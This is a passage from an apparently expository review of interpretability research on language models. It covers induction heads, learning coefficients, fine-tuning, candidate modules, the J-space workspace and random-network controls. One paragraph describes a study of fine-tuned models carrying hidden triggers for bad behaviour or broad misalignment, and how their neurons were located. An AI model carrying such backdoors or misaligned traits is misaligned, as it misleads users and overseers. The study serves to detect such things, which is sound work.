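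Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but the 2022 hypothesis that they account for most of it in large models now looks too broad. Researchers identified them as a possible mechanism by watching them form during training, and later ablations showed which kinds of in-context learning depend on them.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training on artificial data and identified three smaller circuits that interact to form the head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal model with only 19 adjustable quantities. Three grew large and together carried out exactly the two steps above. When the researchers removed the other 16, the head formed slightly sooner. The training history is almost enough to identify the functional unit in this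 model, but the model is far simpler than any useful language model.

### What the training data must contain

Induction heads are useful only if texts repeat themselves. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before they appear is about

$$U=\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

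where $B$ is the number of texts per step and $C$ is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts lowers the number of steps by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference, in models with 50 million to 7 billion weights.

They then trained 60 small models on artificial texts with two adjustable properties. Frequency is how often a token has already appeared earlier in the text, followed by some other token. Reliability is how often the same token follows it again. The fitted boundary for induction heads to form is

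$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

For induction heads to form, the same continuation has to follow a repeated token about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. This reliability matters more than the total number of repeated pairs. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives as many repeated pairs as a frequency of 0.9 with a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. In the second, copying would be wrong nine times out of ten, which presumably makes it a bad strategy.

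Other properties of the data mattered mainly near this boundary. In one such case, heads formed only when a few tokens were very common and most were rare, as in natural language, and the tokens also fell into categories. Aoyama and colleagues mention similar results from Chan and others (2022) in image classification, where models relied more on examples in the prompt and less on what they had memorised when similar items came in clusters.

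### Measuring how tightly training fixes the weights

To find an induction head, researchers have to know what behaviour to look for. They can use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to detect structure without choosing a behaviour first. They do this by measuring how far the weights can move before the model gets worse.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$, and its loss is $w^2$ above the minimum. The loss stays within a small number $\varepsilon$ of the minimum as long as $w$ is between $-\varepsilon^{1/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If the loss is $w^4$ above the minimum instead, the range is $-\varepsilon^{1/4}$ to $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the weight can be up to 0.01 from its best value in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The second solution needs less precision, so it is simpler under the theory.

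With more weights, the range becomes a volume, which shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$, called the local learning coefficient, is 1/2 in the first example and 1/4 in the second. A direction in which the weights can move without changing the loss, as in Kim's rescaling of query and key weights, adds nothing to it, so the coefficient is a rough count of the directions that the data constrain. Researchers estimate it by sampling many random weight settings near the trained ones and averaging the rise in loss. In the refined version for a single head, they vary only that head's weights.

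Susceptibilities connect heads to kinds of text. For a component $C$ and a token $y$ that follows a context $x$,

$$\chi^{C}_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big].$$

Here $\phi_C$ measures how much the loss changes when only the weights of $C$ move, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this token, and $L$ is the average loss. The susceptibility is strongly negative if disturbing the head tends to raise the loss on this token more than on others.

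Most published results come from a two-layer model with 3 million weights and 16 heads. *Structural Inference* (2025) measured how each head responds to different datasets, such as computer code. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reported that the main patterns in these responses linked repeated sequences in the text to the model's induction circuit. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) gave each token a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and used them to draw a map of tokens, coloured by type, such as starts of words, parts of words and numbers. These results are encouraging, but researchers already knew about the induction circuit.

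### A check against a known circuit

By 2026, researchers had applied such methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. But Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that nobody had compared the results with an independently identified mechanism. They made this comparison in Pythia-1B, using all 154 saved copies from its training. The task was to predict the right closing bracket in strings like "( [ ] )". They first used ablations and similar tests to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs, and then measured how tightly the task constrained each part's weights.

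The table shows how well changes in three measures tracked changes in a part's importance, judged by ablation. The last column uses the importance of the typical part instead, so a measure specific to one part should score low there.

| Measure | Correlation with the part's own importance | Correlation with the typical part's importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature of the loss | 0.51 | 0.50 |
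| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Effect of slightly rescaling the part's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares, so we can learn little from it about any particular part. The third measure does much better, but we would expect it to agree with complete ablation, because slightly rescaling a part's output is a small ablation.

The count is closest to the learning coefficient. It tracked importance fairly well for the 118 parts outside the circuit (0.47), but hardly at all for the 26 parts inside it (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit part grows more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged. The measure might therefore help detect a mechanism forming, but it would miss most of its later growth.

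It also works poorly when components are redundant. The eight heads in the first layer can compensate for one another. Their summed curvature tracked the summed damage from removing them one at a time (0.71), but not the damage from removing them together (0.03). In ordinary text with brackets, agreement between geometry and ablation in the finished model fell from 0.64 to 0.16.

At the scale of Pythia-1B, the usual way of estimating the coefficient moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it no longer measured the neighbourhood of the trained weights. Ji and colleagues avoided this by keeping their changes to the weights small.

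They also found that, even before training, a linear probe could recover 86% of the variation in how deeply brackets were nested. For the distance to the most recent unclosed bracket, the figure rose from 3% to 68% during training. Random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, so being able to read something from the activations doesn't show that the model has learned to use it. This matters for any attempt to date a unit by when its information appears.

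### What later training changes

After learning to predict text, most models are trained further. In supervised fine-tuning they imitate example answers, and in reinforcement learning they get rewards for good ones. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, across seven algorithms and ten models. Supervised fine-tuning changes about 85% to 95% of them, according to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025).

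The changed weights could be a functional unit that reinforcement learning finds and adjusts. Training runs with different random seeds, data and algorithms changed many of the same weights, more than expected by chance, which supports this idea. But Mukherjee and colleagues also found that nearly every matrix had a small share of changed weights, and that these together could affect almost every direction the matrix can represent. A distinct unit would probably be more concentrated.

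Rounding is a less interesting explanation for why reinforcement learning appears to leave many weights unchanged. Models often store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of 0.00001 disappears. Near 0.001, they are only 0.000008 apart, so the same change shows up. Reinforcement learning usually takes very small steps, so rounding would hide many of its changes. Rounding could also explain the overlap between runs, because changes show up most easily in small weights, and all runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Counting the changes in a more precise format would help separate the two explanations.

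In either case, the weights that change need not be essential to the model, as super weights are.

Neurons provide more direct evidence that later training builds on existing functions. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original model. Some fine-tuned models had hidden triggers for bad behaviour. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons acquired in pretraining. They also used the comparison to find the neurons behind the new behaviour.

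*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Training Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models on specialised subjects barely changed which neurons were active. That alone doesn't rule out new functions, because a neuron can respond to the same text but produce a different output. However, when the researchers moved activations between models, corresponding regions seemed to do similar jobs before and after fine-tuning. If this holds generally, a fine-tuned model's units mostly originate in pretraining.

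### Whether the same units form again

Training the same architecture from a new random start shows which functions form reliably and which depend on chance. Induction heads form very reliably. *Reading Without a Reader* found a strong one in all eight small models it examined. The best head in each model put 87% to 98% of its attention on the token that induction would copy, compared with about 1% for a random head. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training setups with three random seeds each, and within each setup the heads formed at nearly the same time in every run.

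Individual neurons seem much less consistent. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning they had counterparts in the other models that were active on the same text. The random starting weights apparently affect what most neurons do, just as they affect which coordinates hold the massive activations.

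However, the two results come from different kinds of search. A search for induction heads succeeds if any one head in the model copies well, while the neuron comparison measured the share of all neurons that have a close match. The models may also have more in common than the low percentage suggests. Theus and colleagues aligned separately trained GPT-2 models so well that it would be surprising if nearly all the neurons did unrelated things. A search for matching pairs of neurons could also miss a subject that one model handles with a single neuron and another divides among several, as Cammarata's image models of different sizes did.

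## Whether there are functional units larger than circuits

The circuits in earlier sections mostly explain narrow behaviours, such as closing a string or matching a verb to its subject. A language model might also have larger parts, perhaps one for grammar and one for arithmetic. Human brains seem to have such parts, since some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic.

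A group of parts would count as a functional unit larger than a circuit only if the parts worked together on many different tasks. Damaging the group should impair those tasks but not others. The parts should also have more links with one another than with the rest of the model, because otherwise they may be doing similar work separately.

### Measuring modularity

Network scientists have a standard measure of how well a graph divides into groups, called modularity:

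$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the total strength of the links, and $L_c$ is the total strength of those inside group $c$. The term $d_c$ adds up the strengths of the links attached to each member of the group, so it counts internal links twice. The formula subtracts the share of link strength expected inside groups by chance from the actual share, so a grouping that does no better than chance scores 0.

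The score depends on what counts as a link. Suppose neurons A and B in one MLP matter for arithmetic, and neurons C and D in the next MLP matter for grammar. If we link neurons that matter for the same tasks, the only links are A–B and C–D, and grouping the neurons by task scores 0.5. If we instead link neurons that have a virtual weight between them, A and B each link to C and D but not to each other, because neurons in the same MLP don't feed into one another. The same grouping then scores −0.5.

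Only a graph based on weights can show that the parts of a unit are connected, but counting every large virtual weight would include interference weights. A fair test should compare a proposed group with random groups that have the same number of neurons in each layer, since the neurons' layers determine which links between them are possible.

### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a localizer, which compares brain activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of made-up words. In 2024, Badr AlKhamissi and others used this method on language models, selecting the units that responded more strongly to sentences. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing these units significantly impaired the models' performance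 on language tasks.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the units most involved in grammatical agreement and compared this with removing random sets of the same size. Removing the top 0.5% lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34% on average, while removing a random 0.5% lowered it by 0.97%. With 5% removed, the drops were 15.17% for the top-ranked units and 12.72% for random ones. The top-ranked units matter more than random ones, but removing 5% of units does so much damage that the choice of units makes little difference.

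Even if setting the selected units to zero harms language more than doing the same to random units, that doesn't prove that the model has a language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) argues that the 2024 method may have picked out neurons with extreme activations. Setting those to zero could damage a model's abilities in general, as deleting a super weight does. Random sets would rarely include such neurons, so comparing against them can't rule this out. Researchers also need to check that the model can still do tasks unrelated to language when the selected units are set to zero.

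### Reasoning and social thinking

Jamaa and colleagues looked for units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. They compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs to find the theory-of-mind units, and hard sums with easy ones to find the mathematics units. They then removed the 1% of units that each comparison ranked highest, in 11 language models and five models that also process images.

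Neither localizer worked. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones, and on one set of maths problems, removing the least active units did more damage. Removing the units chosen for mathematics even impaired theory of mind more than removing the units chosen for theory of mind did. This may be because Jamaa and colleagues took their units from the outputs of whole layers. These units appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, and there is less reason to consider those natural units than there is for MLP neurons.

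Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, had much more success with MLP neurons. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They scored neuron $i$ by

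$$\text{attribution}_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\nabla_i\mathcal L,$$

where $z_i$ is its activation and $\nabla_i\mathcal L$ measures how much a small change in that activation affects the choice between the two answers. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and the answer depends on it.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activations with those from the alternative problem, and tested the model on the other tasks. The table shows the average fall in accuracy in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights.

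| Neurons changed | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The damage was selective in every domain, though social reasoning neurons had the weakest effect on their own domain. Setting the neurons to zero or to their average gave similar results. These checks matter because the main test would not affect a neuron that is equally active on both versions of a problem.

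The sets of neurons also overlapped more within domains (12.9%) than between them (3.0%). If each task has 1,000 top neurons, and overlap means the shared neurons as a percentage of all the neurons in either set, two tasks share about 230 neurons when they are in the same domain and about 60 when they are not. We would expect random sets to share one. Each domain therefore looks more like a family of partly overlapping circuits than a single block. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that circuits for different tasks used mostly the same MLPs but different neurons.

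Vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, because social problems mention people and physical ones mention objects. Han and colleagues found that GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that vocabulary alone doesn't separate the kinds of reasoning, and further controls for similar wording supported the same conclusion. They have good evidence of shared use and selective damage, but not yet of a connected unit, because their main results do not include any measure of how strongly the neurons in a domain connect to one another.

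### Separate languages and artificial aphasia

Models might also have separate parts for different languages. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) removed the neurons most specific to English or Chinese from 17 models. Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. The details also changed with the method for ranking neurons. The only result that held up was that most models have some language-specific structure.

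*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) looked for such structure directly in the weights, using gradients to select them. Removing a core set of weights shared by several languages disrupted the models in every language. Removing the top 1% of weights selected for English, Chinese or French had smaller and more selective effects. These results make a shared language system with small additions for each language more plausible than a separate system for each.

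Other researchers have tried to reproduce the effects of brain injuries in language models. People with Broca's aphasia struggle with grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia often speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model's answers resemble those of people with aphasia. It found such heads for 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. In the rest, the models produced scrambled text. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and human experts agreed with it on 90% of those they checked.

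But the classifier also guided the search, which could try many sets of heads until one produced the right symptoms. The result shows that such sets exist, but not that the heads in each set form a functional unit. The evidence would be more convincing if heads found using one task caused the same symptoms on many other tasks while leaving reasoning intact.

### Experts as ready-made modules

Mixture-of-experts models are divided into experts by design, but developers usually set only the number and size of the experts and let training decide what each one does. In Mixtral, a 2024 model with eight experts per layer, the developers looked for experts that specialise in a topic and found no obvious ones. The router sent texts on biology and philosophy to much the same experts. Routing seemed to depend more on the form of the text. For example, the spaces that indent computer code tended to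 go to the same experts.

OLMoE has 64 smaller experts per layer, and its developers found that these specialise more, both in particular tokens and in kinds of text such as code and scientific papers. Smaller experts may specialise more easily, but the two models also differ in other ways. The clearest examples of specialisation by function rather than topic may be the few experts that Su and colleagues found to produce massive activations.

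Even an expert that handled only arithmetic would be at most part of a larger unit. Each layer has its own experts, and nothing in the architecture ties an expert in one layer to a particular expert in the next. An arithmetic unit would have to be a group of experts across many layers that work mainly with one another. Sending all sums through the same experts wouldn't be enough to make those experts a unit, because each one can also use what all the earlier layers have added to the residual stream.

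### A workspace shared by many circuits

A larger unit might instead be something that circuits for many subjects share. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of representations that many different computations can use. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes information available for report and reasoning by broadcasting it widely.

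They found it with the Jacobian lens, the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap later used to read neurons. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. In this case the inputs are the entries of the stream vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The outputs are the entries of the final stream vector at that token or a later one, $t'$. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts and then applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

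$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging removes effects specific to one text. Each token also has its own direction in the stream. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the vectors one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about 10% of its variance.

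When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the stream, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps like this produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

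To check that the J-space was responsible, the researchers found directions for the intermediate concepts by another method and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts worked on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainders. The remainders' success rate fell to 6% when they were kept from affecting the J-space in later layers. The J-space parts had most of the effect, though they typically made up only 10% to 15% of each direction's variance.

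The model doesn't use the J-space for everything. After a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions had little effect on multiple-choice questions, but the most extensive removal made the model fail nearly all two-step questions.

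Gurnee and colleagues found this structure in activations, and nobody has traced it to a set of weights. Their closest evidence is that MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, and that some attention heads specialise in copying J-lens directions between tokens. When the researchers removed the 1% of heads that do this copying best, the model reported a concept inserted into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%, although its most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. These heads help spread the contents of the J-space, but the researchers don't know what puts a concept there. They also have no evidence that the rest of the model consists of separate modules.

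In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. But *J-Space* (2026) reports that they also point out a difference in structure, which is that the J-space is a set of directions in shared units, whereas the brain has neurons dedicated to its workspace.

Nanda wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request and reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, but he considers the J-lens only an approximation to that memory and is not convinced of all the claims about the memory's structure. He also considered whether the model might use a general "Frenchness" direction that leads to both "France" and "Paris", without working out the country first. If so,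 swapping the country should work about as well as swapping the answer, and on some prompts in his reproduction it did. In Anthropic's tests, however, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, which is evidence for two separate steps.

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, Erik Hoel objects that the J-lens measures how strongly an activation influences what the model will say, so it is no surprise that the model can report what the lens finds. This is a good objection to treating the report experiments as a discovery, but it doesn't explain why exchanging Spanish for French affected one task and not the other. Hoel also cites an early outside analysis of open models that did not find the sharp division into early, workspace and output layers seen in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the division is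 more gradual in some models, and that they chose the boundary between the workspace and output layers partly after seeing the results. Researchers can now test for this division more widely, since Neuronpedia provides lenses for 36 models.

### A failed search for abstraction

Abstraction, such as knowing that a Labradoodle is a dog, might also have its own part of the model. *Detecting Conceptual Abstraction in LLMs* (2024) reported an initial indicator of abstraction in attention patterns. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) later searched for it in attention heads and word embeddings, but both searches failed.

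They treated a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog" as evidence that the head connects the two ideas. This assumes that the vector at each position still represents the word there, but by the middle layers each vector had become a mixture of information from several positions. The attention patterns also looked linguistically meaningful even after the researchers shuffled the words' embeddings, so they were not reliable evidence of a relation between the words.

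For embeddings, Abdelhalim and colleagues trained a second model to predict properties that people associate with a word. On one dataset it scored 0.25, close to the maximum of 0.27 that the method could reach even when given the correct properties as input. With shuffled properties it scored 0.10. That is less than half the original score, so the embeddings probably contain some real information, although Abdelhalim and colleagues describe the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the original ones. The bigger problem was that replacing the correct categories with random ones lowered the score only to 0.23. This makes the score a poor measure of abstraction, perhaps because categories are only a few of the properties listed for each word.

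Abstraction may still have a unit of its own despite both failures. The researchers looked at relations between positions and at embeddings from before the first layer, but such a unit could be in the MLPs or spread across many layers.

### What would establish a larger unit in the weights

The neurons that Han and colleagues found are probably the best place to start, because they have already passed the tests of shared use and selective damage. Researchers could use half of a domain's tasks to choose a set of weights, then delete the set and test the model on the other half. The deletion should do much more damage there than in other domains, and more than deleting other weights with similar activity in the same layers. The researchers would then have to show that effective connections are denser within the set than in comparable random sets. Finding a similar unit in a second model trained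 from a new random start would be strong evidence that the first was not an accident.

Researchers could test this procedure on models with deliberately built-in modules, such as those that Roland and colleagues trained. A good method should find the modules without using information about where they are, and should find nothing similar after the neurons are randomly reassigned to groups. If it passed both tests, a negative result on an ordinary model would be real evidence that the model has no such units.

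## How to tell a real unit from an artefact of the method

Methods for finding units nearly always find something. A search for modules divides any network into groups, and an autoencoder produces a dictionary from any set of activations. Before trusting a result, researchers need to know what the same method finds in an untrained network and whether another explanation fits the results equally well. They also need to know whether other parts of the network compensated when the unit was removed, hiding its effect, and whether changing the unit has the effect expected from its description.

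### Controls: running the method on a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Parts of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis had checked so many places that some passed the test by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems, and recommends a control that is easy to run on an artificial network. Researchers give the network random weights, repeat the whole analysis, and see whether the result still appears.

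They do this for $B$ random copies. If $T$ is the score on the trained model and $T_b$ the score on copy $b$, then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random copies score at least as well as the trained model, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05 if none of them scores as well as the trained model.

The paper tries this on linear probes. One set of probes classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative using BERT's activations. At every layer, these probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A probe can succeed on a random copy by recognising words, because "terrible" and "wonderful" still give different vectors after passing through random layers. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment. Probes that identified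 parts of speech beat those on the random copies only at BERT's middle layers.

In a third test, probes on Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings, and only their layers were random. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, and the trained layers did clearly better than that. So the trained layers add or preserve some information about geography, but someone who probed only the last layer would have credited them with much that was already in the embeddings.

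In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights of the same average size and spread. A language model described each feature, and the feature's score measured how well the model could use that description to pick out the tokens that activate it. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. They fell nearly to chance only in a further control, where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

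Defenders of autoencoders reply that features that are easy to describe get higher scores. Bricken and colleagues had already tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "nature", and the team could make little sense of the others. Single-token features score well because a description like "the word *nature*" nearly always predicts their activations correctly.

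Heap and colleagues themselves provide evidence for this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models most features remained specific to one or a few tokens. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained models that the standard score did not show.

A control can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder move only slightly from its random values, and trained the rest as usual.

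| Measure | Fully trained | With a restricted random part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each feature direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting direction (a cosine similarity of 0.8). At that limit, a direction can still have a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. The test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the researchers knew which features the autoencoders should recover. They mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four autoencoder designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features,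 nearly all of them common ones. The fourth design recovered 43% of the features.

If a feature outperforms a random-network baseline, training contributed to it, but the model might still not use it. A network with completely random weights is an easier baseline to beat than one with random layers on top of trained embeddings. Drori used a different kind of control, which kept the trained weights but tested a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned.

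### Uniqueness: whether another account fits as well

A unit can depend on training and still be only one of many explanations that fit the same network. Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Its last two neurons have the activations below, and the network subtracts 1 from their sum and divides the result by 2 to get its output.

| Inputs | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
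|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher counts any activation above 0 as "true", so A detects that at least one input is 1, B detects that they are not both 1, and the output is true when A *and* B are true. Another researcher counts only an activation of 2 as "true", so A detects that only the first input is 1, B detects that only the second is 1, and the output is true when A *or* B is true. Both accounts give the right output for all four input combinations, but they differ on what each neuron detects and how the network combines the two.

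Researchers often try to settle such disputes by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) but set A to 0, its value on (0, 0). The first account predicts an output of 0 and the second predicts 1, but the network outputs 0.5 because it is adding two graded quantities. Neither account is quite right, although both passed the original test perfectly.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many accounts fit real trained networks of about this size. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent descriptions each in terms of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked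 for neurons that responded to swaps as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms matched the network, in a total of 159 different placements.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit descriptions per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts because the researchers skipped the densest circuits.

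Language models may be less ambiguous than this suggests. A circuit with only two binary inputs has few chances to fail, while a language model's circuit has to work on a huge variety of texts. Training one small network to compute several logic gates at once also reduced the number of possible explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. But a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in language models needs to show why.

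Better tests can rule out some accounts of how a network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input $X$, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With the other node set to 0, either node alone reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two single-node circuits are the same size and the network uses both nodes. If A is set to 1 when $X$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, leaving only the full circuit. Adversarial ablation, as in VPD, also requires a circuit to pass more than one easy test.

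### Choosing the shortest description

If several accounts survive, researchers can prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. The principle of minimum description length counts the bits in the explanation and the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

$$L=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{corrections}).$$

In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde and others proposed judging autoencoders this way instead of by sparsity. In the model with three colours and three shapes, a sparsity penalty favours a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations. Naming one of the nine takes $\log_2 9\approx3.17$ bits, the same as naming a colour and a shape separately at about 1.58 bits each. But a dictionary of separate colours and shapes has only six entries to write down, so the total description is shorter, and judging by description length can favour that dictionary instead.

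Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a paper from May, turn this into a general definition using category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another. They require an explanation based on the model's parts to agree with one based on its behaviour. It must also be detailed enough for somebody to rebuild each part $f$ that it explains:

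$$d\big(f,\;f_{\text{rebuilt}}\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the error and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the user will accept. Among the explanations that meet these conditions, the best is the least complex.

In the XOR example, this definition exposes a flaw in both accounts but gives no reason to prefer either. Each account gives a single label to two activations that differ by 1, so reconstructing the neurons from the labels will produce an error of at least 0.5 for one of those activations. A tolerance below 0.5 rules out both accounts. A higher tolerance allows both, and they are equally long if every gate adds the same length.

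The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary available. A person who has a term for "plural subject" can describe a neuron more briefly than one who has to list examples. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity is subjective in this way, and replace it with a bound that a computer can calculate from the model's structure. The bound makes the choice repeatable, but somebody still has to show that people find the model descriptions it favours easiest to understand.

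Even if one candidate explanation fits the chosen tests better than all the others, a kind of explanation that nobody included in the search could still be right. Researchers who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, but anyone who claims to have found *the* unit behind a behaviour does.

### Backups: when other parts hide the damage

In the example with two copies of $X$, removing either A or B leaves every output unchanged, so separate ablations would make both look useless. Language models also show self-repair, in which later parts respond differently after a removal and make up for some of the loss. A team at DeepMind named this the hydra effect in 2023. Wang and colleagues had earlier seen an extreme case in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output, the gap between the logits of the two names shrank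 by only about 5%.

To measure self-repair, we can compare a head's direct effect $D$, which is what it adds to the correct token's logit straight through the residual stream, with the total fall in that logit $F$ when we remove it:

$$\text{share repaired}=1-\frac{F}{D}.$$

If a head adds 2.0 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the rest of the model has repaired 70% of the damage. Removing another head that adds only 0.8 but has no backup lowers the logit by the full 0.8, so ablation ranks it above the first head, although it normally contributes less than half as much.

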